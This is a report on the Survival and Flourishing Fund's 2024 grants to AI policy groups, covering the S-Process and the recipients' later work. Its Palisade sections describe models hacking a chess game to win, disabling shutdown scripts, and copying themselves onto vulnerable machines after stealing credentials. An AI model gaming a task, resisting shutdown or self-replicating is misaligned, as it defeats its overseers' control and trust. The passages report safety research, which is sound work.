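# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants to AI governance, policy and public communication groups

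## How the fund chose its grants in 2024

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is an American philanthropic project that collects applications from organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival, invites outsiders to judge them and publishes recommendations for donors. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. In 2024 SFF ran one large round for Tallinn and recommended $19.01 million in grants. On a simple count, about half went to groups that study AI policy, lobby for it or explain the risks of AI to the public. The rest went to technical research on AI safety, biosecurity and other projects.

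SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises applications and evaluations so that donors can decide where to give. It tells applicants that it is not a grantmaking entity and distributes no grants. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity passing on Tallinn's money. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and co-founder of that charity, established SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity. With this type of account, the donor gives up the money and advises on its use, and the charity makes the grant. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, pays the grants to for-profit firms. An "SFF grant" is therefore, strictly, a recommendation that someone else carries out. SFF asks recipients for no reports and says that in general it does not track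 what they do afterwards.

How much a US policy group may lobby and campaign depends on its tax status, as Chung (2024) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A section 501(c)(3) charity may lobby only to a limited extent and may not take part in election campaigns. A section 501(c)(4) "social welfare organization" may lobby without limit, and may campaign as long as that is not its primary activity. The IRS, the US tax authority, decides whether a charity lobbies too much by looking at all the circumstances, including the time staff and volunteers spend on lobbying and the money it takes. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption, and the IRS does not let it convert to a 501(c)(4) afterwards. An organisation that wants to do research and also lobby heavily has good reason to set up two bodies, which is why the 2024 list contains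 both the Center for AI Safety and a separate Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

### Getting into the round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) required applicants to submit three linked forms by July 1. SFF had not previously required one of them, a request for a Speculation Grant, which is a quick early grant that a single "Speculator" can approve from an allowance of Tallinn's money. Applicants needed to win one by July 17 to guarantee that the round's evaluators would look at their applications. The evaluators could also consider applicants without one but did not have to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in 2021 and 2024, gives the minimum grant as $10,000 in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024).

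By February 2025, about 40 Speculators held allowances worth a total of roughly $20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. The size of each allowance depends on results. In SFF's example, a Speculator with $200,000 recommends a $50,000 grant. The next round's evaluators enter values which imply that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent at the value of the round's best dollar. If Tallinn's refill budget works out to $3 for each dollar of that measure, the Speculator gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to direct. Speculators can recommend grants that the evaluators will dislike, but their allowances will shrink.

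Mowshowitz thought the new requirement greatly raised the average quality of the applications that reached the round. It also gave the first decision to a fairly small group that overlaps with the evaluators, who made the next one. Four of the six 2024 evaluators whose names are public appear on SFF's list of Speculators from February 2025. As a partial safeguard, SFF removes the values a person entered as an evaluator when it scores that person's Speculation Grants.

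### Twelve Recommenders on three tracks

Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, took part in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the six who let SFF publish their names. The blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Deger Turan of the forecasting site Metaculus were on the Main Track. Mowshowitz and the AI ethics researcher Nell Watson were on the Freedom Track, and Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face was on the Fairness Track.

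The Main Track was the old process under a new name, with six Recommenders and a planned budget of $3–10 million. The other two tracks were new, each with three Recommenders and a planned budget of $1–3 million. Applicants could flag their application for one of the new tracks, but all three panels could consider any eligible application.

SFF defined a fair society as one in which morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's life chances, and a free society as one in which people can pursue their own goals, alone or in groups, without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. It then listed what each panel was looking for. The Freedom list covered free speech that someone hears, privacy, private property, freedom of association, and the right of self-governing territories to regulate technology in their own ways. The Fairness list covered the interests of the "global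 majority" in AI, monopolistic practices by AI developers, conflicts and abuses arising from discrimination, and wider representation in decisions about AI and in its benefits.

SFF said it separated the tracks because some values are championed mainly by the left or mainly by the right. A process that looks for bipartisan agreement, it argued, tends to under-fund those values even where everyone would benefit. A dedicated panel lets people who hold the value judge the applications. SFF denied that the tracks stand for right and left, and said that each value only happens to seem partisan in today's politics. The two lists of values do resemble the language of the two American parties a good deal, as SFF more or less concedes. Still, Mowshowitz's account from inside the Freedom Track fits the denial fairly well. He asked in the first session how much weight freedom should get, and was told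 some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. He moved the few applications that made a strong case on freedom up his list, and otherwise funded what he thought best.

Mowshowitz was less happy that the three Freedom Recommenders could compare notes only with one another, which made it hard to divide up the work. Each Recommender had well over 100 applications to consider, with three or four three-hour meetings and whatever reading they could fit around them. SFF required only that they skim each application that had won a Speculation Grant. Mowshowitz read most applications once and made calls about a few. By his account, roughly $1 million depended on his decisions alone. He was most confident when someone he trusted was on a project or vouched for it, and he admitted that this favours insiders. For small policy groups without a track record, that may have mattered as much as any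 formal rule. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* page shows that SFF kept both special tracks, with the same definitions, for its 2026 round.

### From opinions to dollars

Each Recommender enters an estimate, for every group, of how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding (a marginal utility function). Software then simulates the spending. It takes the Recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 of that person's budget to the group where their estimates show it would do the most good, given what the group has already received, until the budgets run out. SFF calls this procedure the S-Process, for "Simulation Process".

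A small invented case shows how it works. Recommenders A and B have $100,000 each and three groups to choose from.

| Group | A's value per dollar | B's value per dollar | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for the first $60,000, then 3 | 2 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Y | 5 | 3 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Z | 0 | 9 for the first $80,000, then 1 | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

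A's money goes to X for the first 60 turns. Another dollar for X is then worth only 3 to A, so the remaining $40,000 goes to Y. B's money goes to Z until Z has $80,000, after which Y is B's best remaining option too. Z ends up with the largest grant even though A thinks it worthless. A committee that needed both members' consent would have given Z nothing. In the S-Process, one strong supporter is enough, so a group that everybody mildly approves of can receive less than one they disagree about.

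That suits what SFF calls hits-based giving, in which a donor accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. It ought to suit policy work too, where success is rare and hard to measure. Mowshowitz was not convinced that it went far enough, and complained that it was still hard to get people to back long shots, including "policy efforts that seem in way over their heads but that just might work".

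Any earlier Speculation Grant is subtracted from the result. If Z already had a $30,000 Speculation Grant, it would receive only $50,000 more. In general, a group with a recommendation of R and an earlier Speculation Grant of S receives a further max(0, R − S), so it never has to pay anything back. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had a Speculation Grant of $260,000 and a recommendation of $53,000, so it kept the $260,000 and received nothing more.

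The table takes the budgets of A and B as given, but in a real round the Funder (Tallinn, in 2024) sets them last, after seeing the Recommenders' reasoning and what each would fund. These budgets strongly affect the grants. If A gets $150,000 and B gets $50,000, Z falls from $80,000 to $50,000 and Y rises from $60,000 to $90,000. Oliver Habryka, who helped to build the S-Process, explained the reasoning for this order in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. A donor who decides last knows where the money will go before committing it. The donor can also catch Recommenders who game the process by ranking a good group low because someone else will probably fund it. Mowshowitz described doing something close to this in 2024. He strongly marked down programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected others to rate them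 highly, though he also thought that money and time were too short for them.

In 2024 SFF also let Tallinn make some final adjustments to the grant amounts. The published figures do not separate his changes from the simulation's output, so outsiders cannot tell how much he affected the grants. The total exceeded SFF's estimate of $5–15 million, with the Main and Freedom Tracks above their planned ceilings and the Fairness Track within its range.

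The Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated Recommender, also had money to direct. Its value for each further dollar to a group is the equal-weighted average of the values the real Recommenders entered. This partly offsets the bias towards champions. Suppose each of the twelve Recommenders has a different favourite, worth 10 to them and 0 to the others, and all twelve value another group at 4. They will spend on their favourites first and may never reach the other group. But the average value of each favourite is about 0.8, so the Synthetic Mean Recommender funds the shared second choice first. Something like this seems to have happened to The Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab, which received money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender but none from the three tracks. As Mowshowitz noted, it also gave Recommenders a reason to score groups they did not intend to fund themselves.

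### The reward for asking for more

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz warned that the S-Process rewards applicants who ask for a lot of money, because of how Recommenders entered their values. For each group, Recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how sharply the line between the two should bend, with a straight line as the default.

Doubling a request that the Recommender believes doubles the grant. Suppose two groups are equally good, the first dollar to each is worth 10, and the Recommender's money runs out once a further dollar is worth less than 5. One group can make a case for at most $100,000 and the other for $1 million. The value of a further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at those amounts, so it reaches 5 halfway, and the groups get $50,000 and $500,000. In general, the grant is L × (1 − c/v), where L is the last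 useful dollar, c is the cut-off and v is the value of the first dollar. Recommenders could bend the line to resist this effect, but doing so was awkward.

In 2024 SFF let Recommenders build the line from several straight pieces instead. A Recommender could now say that a group should get its first $100,000 with very high priority and little or nothing beyond that, whatever it had asked for. A's value for X in the table has this shape. Mowshowitz found the change very helpful. Many of the applicants he saw that year asked for far more than they had ever spent, and he went through his list once just to correct for the size of the requests. He guessed that asking for more still helped applicants on the margin, though less than before, and said that it had backfired with at least one Recommender.

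The newer method depends on Recommenders drawing lines that match what they believe. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical account by a Recommender in the 2026 round, describes an experienced colleague whose lines at first implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after the author objected. SFF's staff replied with corrections to other parts of the account but not this one. Another Recommender, who thought he might be the colleague, said the limit had made more sense in context.

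## What the groups were awarded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $19.01 million in grants to 80 recipients, about $4 million more than the top of its forecast. Speculation Grants had already covered $3.99 million of this, which left $15.02 million to pay. The expected total cost to Tallinn was $19.86 million, slightly more than the recommended total, because seven groups had received early grants larger than the round's recommendation and kept the difference. The largest difference was for a laboratory at the Australian National University, which already had $480,000 when the round recommended $32,000.

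SFF warned that some grants might fall through if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to arrange. Its running list of all its grants still has the same amounts for the groups discussed here, with three small exceptions where the early grant was the larger figure. The list records recommendations, so it does not prove that the grants were paid.

### Half of the round

Thirty-five recipients work mainly on AI policy, advocacy, law or public understanding. Together they received $9.51 million, almost exactly half of the round, and the top eleven received $6.8 million of that. SFF does not sort its grants by subject, so this grouping is the report's own. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars, and some rows are off by one because SFF rounds its figures.

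| Group | Kind of work | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund | US lobbying and advocacy | 1,508 | 42 | 0 | 71 | 1,621 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | UK think tank | 1,037 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 1,083 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of AI capabilities | 586 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 586 |
| Safe AI Forum | International dialogues | 545 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 580 |
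| Tarbell Fellowship | AI journalism | 507 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 520 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | US think tank | 388 | 66 | 0 | 64 | 518 |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasting | 71 | 352 | 0 | 82 | 505 |
| Global Shield | Policy on catastrophic risks | 39 | 353 | 0 | 32 | 424 |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | International governance | 344 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 364 |
| Brown University AI Governance Lab | Academic research | 0 | 0 | 326 | 0 | 326 |
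| Center for AI Policy | US lobbying | 185 | 64 | 0 | 39 | 288 |
| 24 other groups | | 932 | 883 | 347 | 534 | 2,697 |
| All 35 groups | | 6,142 | 1,771 | 687 | 912 | 9,512 |
| Whole round | | 11,780 | 3,290 | 2,260 | 1,690 | 19,010 |

The share is about half, but the exact figure depends on which groups are counted. The count excludes CAIS itself, which was awarded $1,146,000 and does technical research as well as advocacy. Including it brings the total to $10.66 million, or 56% of the round. The count includes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Global Shield, which also work on dangers other than AI. Without those two, the share falls to 42%.

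Much of the other half went to technical research and to organizations that support other people's work. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, received $639,000. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which regrants money, received $530,000, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, received $522,000.

The remaining 24 groups shared $2.7 million. This table sorts them by the panel, or simulated Recommender, that supplied the largest part of each grant.

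| Largest source | Groups and total recommendations |
|---|---|
| Main Track | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology $278,000; Langsikt $199,000; Good Ancestors Policy $171,000; Center for Law and AI Risk $134,000; The Midas Project $31,000; Legal Safety Lab $29,000 |
| Freedom Track | AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research $184,000; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy $183,000; Effective Institutions Project $145,000; AI Policy Institute $142,000; Talos Network $123,000; Convergence $67,000; Global Catastrophic Risk Institute $53,000; CeSIA $48,000; Psychosecurity Ethics $38,000; Technology Strategy Roleplay $9,000 |
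| Fairness Track | AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme $280,000; Oxford China Policy Lab $219,000; Foxglove $5,000 |
| Synthetic Mean | The Future Society $97,000; SaferAI $95,000; Pour Demain $70,000; Encode Justice $50,000; AI Safety Info $47,000 |

The median grant among the 35 groups was $171,000. Thirteen groups were awarded less than $100,000 each and $639,000 together, not much more than Palisade alone. The three exceptions in SFF's running list are all among the 24 groups. Because of early grants, the Effective Institutions Project ended up with $210,000, AI Safety Info with $60,000 and Technology Strategy Roleplay with $49,256, so the 35 groups should have received about $9.63 million.

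All 35 grants were for general support, so none paid for a particular report or campaign. Many went through another charity. Epistea received the money for the AI Futures Project, Founders Pledge received it for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the Hack Foundation received it for the AI Policy Institute. Anyone tracing the grants through charity accounts would have to look under the names of the receiving charities.

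### Why Palisade's total is $586,000

SFF lists Palisade's grant as $586,000, followed by $230,000 in parentheses. The $586,000 total includes a $230,000 Speculation Grant that Palisade already had, so Palisade was due another $356,000.

The same mistake would cause a larger error for the CAIS Action Fund, raising its total from $1,621,000 to $2,741,000. The Action Fund received $1,120,000 before the round ended, almost a quarter of all the early money given to the round's recipients. The average Speculator had an allowance of around $500,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures from early 2025, so several of them probably contributed. The Recommenders could add to the early money but not reduce it, so more than two-thirds of the largest governance grant was settled before they finished their work.

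### Which panel paid

Governance and communication groups received a little over half of the money from the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender, but only 30% of the money from the Fairness Track. The Main Track gave 85% of its governance money to the eleven largest groups, while the Freedom Track split its governance money about equally between those eleven and the other 24.

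Budgets may explain part of this. The six Main Recommenders directed about $2 million each on average, and the three on the Freedom Track about $1.1 million. A Recommender with $2 million can direct $500,000 to a favourite group and still have most of the budget left. Small policy groups depended heavily on the Freedom Track, which had less than a third of the Main Track's budget.

The track that funded a group is a poor guide to what the group works on. Palisade got all its money from the Main Track, while Global Shield got 83% from the Freedom Track and the AI Futures Project got 70% from it. Neither Global Shield nor the AI Futures Project is obviously more concerned with liberty than Palisade. It seems more likely that particular people on the Freedom Track liked them. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, his guide for other donors, Mowshowitz (2024) rated the AI Futures Project the most obvious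 one to fund of all the applications he had seen.

An award of zero also doesn't mean that a panel rejected a group. The Freedom Track gave Palisade nothing, yet Mowshowitz recommended Palisade to other donors with high confidence. Once the Main Track had given Palisade $586,000, a Recommender on another panel could think highly of the group and still see better uses for the next $1,000.

The Fairness Track's six largest grants, which made up 84% of its money, went to recipients that got nothing from the Main or Freedom Tracks: the AI Objectives Institute, the Berkeley computer scientist Emma Pierson, the Brown laboratory, the Basis Research Institute, an organisation called JUSTICE and Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. If SFF had given the same budget to the Main Track's Recommenders, most of these recipients would probably have got little or nothing. The Fairness Track's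 share is so low because four of the six fall outside the governance count.

SFF also lets Recommenders publicly disown a grant, and marks the grant with one asterisk for each Recommender who does. The only recipient with asterisks is the Charter Cities Institute, which has two and is not one of the 35 governance groups. The lack of asterisks among the governance groups is weak evidence that Recommenders agreed on those grants, since a Recommender who thought a grant was wasteful might not have wanted to say so in public.

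### What another $10 million would have added

SFF also worked out where more money would have gone, hoping other donors would supply it. For its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), it reran the simulation with $5 million and then $10 million more, dividing the extra among the Recommenders in proportion to Tallinn's weighting of them. It published only recommendations of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the group's request, so a zero here may represent a small amount.

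| Group | Recommended | Extra from another $5 million | Extra from another $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute | $364,000 | $190,000 | $450,000 |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $180,000 | $370,000 |
| CAIS Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $140,000 | $290,000 |
| Brown University AI Governance Lab | $326,000 | $90,000 | $190,000 |
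| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $0 | $180,000 |
| The Future Society | $97,000 | $0 | $130,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

These figures help to separate groups that ran into the limit of the budget from groups that the Recommenders thought had enough. Another $10 million would have made the round about half as large again. It would have raised Palisade's grant by 70%, to nearly $1 million, and more than doubled those of the Simon Institute and The Future Society. The Action Fund's would have grown by only 18%. The AI Futures Project had received almost as much as Palisade but would have gained far less, so its supporters had apparently already given it most of what they thought it could use well. (CAIS itself would have gained $640,000, more than any other recipient listed.)

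The simulation assumes that the Recommenders' estimates hold at funding levels they had less reason to think about. They had so little time that they probably took less care over estimates that could not change a grant in the actual round.

### Tallinn's other channel in 2024

SFF also directed Tallinn's money outside the round that year. Its *Initiative Committee* page lists 28 gifts and grants for 2024, totaling $16.6 million, not far short of the round's total. The committee takes no applications and approaches people whose work it wants to support. Tallinn, Critch and another SFF adviser, Eric Rogstad, discuss the options, and two to five anonymous voters approve or reject each one.

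The committee's largest grant in 2024 was $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, for the Safe AI for Humanity programme. CAIS received $1 million for general support and $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. The CAIS Action Fund received a separate $1 million. The committee also gave $500,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum runs, $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology and $300,000 to the AI Policy Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list includes the same grants.

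Some groups received about as much money from the committee as from the round, or more. The AI Policy Institute received more than twice as much from the committee. Across both channels, SFF directed $2.45 million to CAIS and $2.62 million to the Action Fund, or about $5.1 million in total. The round accounted for little more than half of that.

SFF also ran a smaller round in 2024 for computer chips with built-in mechanisms for controlling how people use them. Tallinn put in about $2.7 million, which is not included in the $19.01 million.

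### Insiders and conflicts of interest

Mowshowitz said he had tried to correct for insiders' advantage but probably had not done enough. Even for the applicants he looked into most closely, he usually did little outside the group discussions beyond spending 30 to 60 minutes on the phone. He apologised to outsiders whose strong projects he might have supported if he had had time to investigate them.

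One of his corrections was to favour organisations that other donors would find hard to assess, and to give well-known ones small amounts as a show of support. The Freedom Track's grants fit this approach. It gave a total of $69,000 to the round's three largest recipients, the CAIS Action Fund, CAIS and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and $353,000 to Global Shield. Two other Recommenders helped to produce these figures, so they only suggest that he followed this approach.

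It is unclear whether this correction helps outsiders. A group that is hard to assess from the outside may be easy to assess for someone with the right contacts. The Effective Institutions Project got its entire $145,000 recommendation from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz vouched for it, saying that confidential information confirmed it had helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab. He may well have been right, but a newcomer could not have supplied that kind of evidence. He also wrote that he relied especially on people who had shown they could build and use connections, because it was so hard to tell what worked in AI policy. That is a sensible way to choose lobbyists, but it makes it harder for new ones to get started.

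The size of the insider advantage is unknown. SFF's announcement lists the 80 recipients but not the unsuccessful applicants, so outsiders cannot compare the success rates of newcomers and familiar applicants.

Two of the Freedom Track's three Recommenders are on record as leading projects that it funded. The track recommended $33,000 for Balsa, Mowshowitz's policy group, and $38,000 for Psychosecurity Ethics, led by Nell Watson. Both recommendations came entirely from the Freedom Track, with nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The sums are small, about 2% of the track's money. Balsa does not work on AI and is not among the 35. Its main project is repealing the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports.

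The figures by track do not show how much each Recommender directed to each group. In the 2021 round, Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest at the start and voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the group but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund it. If SFF kept that rule in 2024, Mowshowitz and Watson could not have funded their own projects. But neither the 2024 announcement nor SFF's page of answers for applicants states a rule on conflicts, and the only recusal SFF publicly describes is for scoring Speculation Grants. Mowshowitz wrote that he was excited to help get Psychosecurity Ethics funded, so at least some of its support came from someone other than Watson. There is no comparable statement for Balsa, and no evidence that either Recommender directed money to their own project.

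He did disclose a conflict over Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and was recommended $513,500. He was on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity through which Lightcone received some of its 2024 money, and his writing appears on LessWrong. The Initiative Committee also gave him an "unconditional gift" of $200,000 in 2024. Its list does not show whether the gift came before, during or after his work as a Recommender.

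The Survival and Flourishing Fund's February 2025 list of Speculators also includes the leaders of two grantees, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone and David Kristoffersson of Convergence. Lightcone received a Speculation Grant of $420,000 and Convergence one of $20,000. The list dates from after those grants, and SFF does not say who approved them.

Tallinn's link to CAIS involves far more money. He has sat on its board, and CAIS and its Action Fund received the two largest grants in the round, totalling $2.77 million. The money was his own, and donors often support charities on whose boards they sit. The link matters because SFF presents the amounts as coming from a process that draws on independent judgement, while Tallinn set the Recommenders' budgets and could adjust the final figures. The Recommenders supported both bodies, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender gave $77,000 to CAIS and $71,000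 to the Action Fund, both among its larger grants. The published record does not show whether Tallinn changed either total, or whether he stood aside when the committee approved its own $2.3 million for the two bodies.

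## What the recipients set out to do, and what they have done

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement gives little idea of what each group planned, because the grants were for general support. The main evidence is what the groups wrote about themselves and the notes on most of them that Mowshowitz published for other donors that year. Neither source is neutral, since the groups were raising money and Mowshowitz was mostly describing groups he wanted people to fund. The effects of a general grant are also hard to identify, because it pays for salaries, rent and everything else, and a group may have several donors.

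### Palisade's experiments

Mowshowitz summarised Palisade's aim in 2024 as demonstrating AI capabilities to decision makers. In his experience, people in national security and government who did not follow AI closely needed very concrete examples, and he thought too few groups were supplying them. By August 2024 Open Philanthropy, which advised the foundation Good Ventures, had recommended $1,680,000 in general support for Palisade. It said Palisade studied the misuse of current AI systems and how advances in hacking, deception and persuasion affect the risk of catastrophe. SFF's $586,000 was about a quarter of the two grants combined, so a quarter is a fair first guess at its share of the credit for what Palisade did next.

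Palisade's hacking tests stayed closest to the original plan. Palisade ran a live contest with the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, in which AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges and matched the top human teams. In a separate test on elite hacking competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. Palisade became known for two other experiments, which tested whether models would break the rules of a game and whether they would prevent people from switching them off.

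Palisade's researchers told seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. They ran hundreds of trials with each model in January and February 2025, and had the models write their reasoning behind each move in a scratchpad that the researchers could read. Time reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%, in one case by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% of trials and never succeeded. No other model tried without a hint from the researchers.

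Ladish, Palisade's director, called the numbers approximate, because developers change their models without telling anyone. In early tests o1-preview had hacked more often. The rate then fell, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's guardrails, and Palisade left the early results out. The newer o1 and o3-mini did not hack at all, though Palisade's later fundraising appeal wrongly says the experiment was on "o1". Palisade found a larger effect when it repeated the experiment with o3.

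The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to calling this cheating. López's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* quotes his argument that the models had solved the task with the moves available to them, which included rewriting the board. On this view, the researchers should have told the models to play by the rules before drawing conclusions about disobedience. In one of its notes, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". This gives some support to both sides, because the note distinguishes fair from unfair play but also reflects a correct reading of the instructions. The result seems useful even if "cheating" is the wrong word, because people who give an agent a job rarely list every method it must not use.

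In Palisade's shutdown experiment, models worked through a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper on self-preservation in AI. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that critics blamed ambiguous instructions and poor training incentives. Palisade then made the instructions more explicit, telling the models that they must allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and that this took priority over every other instruction. Most models resisted less often. OpenAI's o3 still sometimes resisted, and the rate of resistance for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%.

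The critics still have a point. A model might reasonably take a sudden shutdown notice in the middle of an easy quiz for part of the puzzle, and some wordings of the instructions stop the behaviour altogether in o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Palisade's explanation is similar to theirs. It thinks the most likely cause is that training by trial and error teaches some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions. Palisade's director, Ladish, made the same case in May 2026 on *All Compute Is Food*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he attributed the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than the "survival drive" described in headlines.

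Critics also complained that the test settings were too artificial. In ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, replies that AI companies do not want this behaviour even in contrived settings, so the results show where safety techniques fall short. In February 2026 Palisade Research released a demonstration in slightly more realistic conditions, in which the model controlling a robot resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this rarer in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

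In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Palisade Research conceded that current work on model behaviour mostly produces existence proofs. These show that a model sometimes does something under certain conditions, but not when or why. For 2026, Palisade planned to vary prompts, settings and model versions systematically, and to examine the internals of models whose weights are public. This is a better research programme than producing another striking demonstration, though its results will probably be harder to explain to legislators.

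Its other plan for 2026 was to study self-replication, and it published a result in May. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes the test. Researchers gave AI agents ordinary Linux tools and told them to copy themselves onto machines with deliberate security flaws. An agent had to break in, steal credentials, transfer a model's files and start a working copy that could attack the next machine. Within 12 months, the success rate for the whole sequence rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

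In a remark quoted in Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Ladish warned that the world was fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Outside experts were less alarmed. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence considered the intrusion steps fairly standard and thought the most powerful models needed too many resources to spread this way. Others noted that moving such large files across a monitored network would attract attention. The experiment supports Ladish's view of the trend, but it is weaker evidence about well-defended computers because Palisade chose targets that an attacker could break into.

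In August 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) discussed reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These incidents weaken the objection that agents misbehave only in artificial tests, though they do not confirm Palisade's findings on shutdown or replication.

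### Palisade's audience

By the end of 2025, Palisade had briefed dozens of policymakers, including members of Congress and executive branch officials, and had hired Dave Kasten to lead a full-time presence in Washington. It found that officials valued its explanations of its own research and of other people's, such as the evaluation group METR's work on the growing length of tasks AI can complete. The Republican congressman Scott Perry cited Palisade by name in a House hearing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, referred to the shutdown results in the New York Times. This is good evidence that Palisade reached the people it set out to reach in 2024, though Palisade names no law or government decision that followed in its appeal.

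Palisade also tried to reach the general public. Petr Lebedev, a former writer and director for the science channel Veritasium, led a communications effort that drew 800,000 views on Instagram in just over a month, and Palisade launched a YouTube channel in February 2026. Lebedev later started his own channel. According to his page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, one of his Palisade videos, about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, received 800,000 views.

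The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described social video as a change of strategy for AI safety advocates, who had spent the previous decade trying to persuade elite institutions. To show how much the messenger matters, it gave the example of ControlAI, a campaign group not on the 2024 list. ControlAI got about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel over 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for one video it paid an established creator to make with it. Ladish has also found large audiences through other outlets, including the celebrity news site TMZ, which ran *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026) in September 2026.

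### The fight over SB 1047

The CAIS Action Fund's best-known work in 2024 was on SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the Action Fund co-sponsored. The bill would have required companies to safety-test AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that it would have set a de facto national standard because there was no federal law, and that the tech industry lobbied intensely against it.

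According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the state Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May 2024. In August, after advice from industry, Wiener removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

The newsletter From the New World collected some of the objections. Newsom said that a California-only approach might be justified but had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Democrats on the House science committee complained that the bill focused on extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable harms. Another critic traced the bill to the fears of Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, and reported that he put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 80%. In a California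 State Senate press release responding to the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund called the bill common sense and said experts thought catastrophic threats could arrive quickly. Hendrycks's motives have little bearing on whether the tests were worthwhile, but they help explain why opponents could present a bill about testing as science fiction.

Mowshowitz credited CAIS and its Action Fund with a key role in getting SB 1047 as far as it went. The 2024 grants can account for only a limited part of that role, because the Senate had passed the bill before SFF's July 1 application deadline. The large early grant to the Action Fund may have helped during the summer, but the rest of the award probably came too late.

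Two smaller recipients also supported SB 1047. One of them, Encode Justice, organises young people, mostly as volunteers, and had helped with the bill on what Mowshowitz called a shoestring budget. It wanted to hire professional staff, but its $50,000 from SFF would have covered little of the cost. Mowshowitz supported it despite worrying that youth groups tend to drift towards left-wing causes. After the veto, Encode Justice, the Action Fund and a third group, Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill's supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation.

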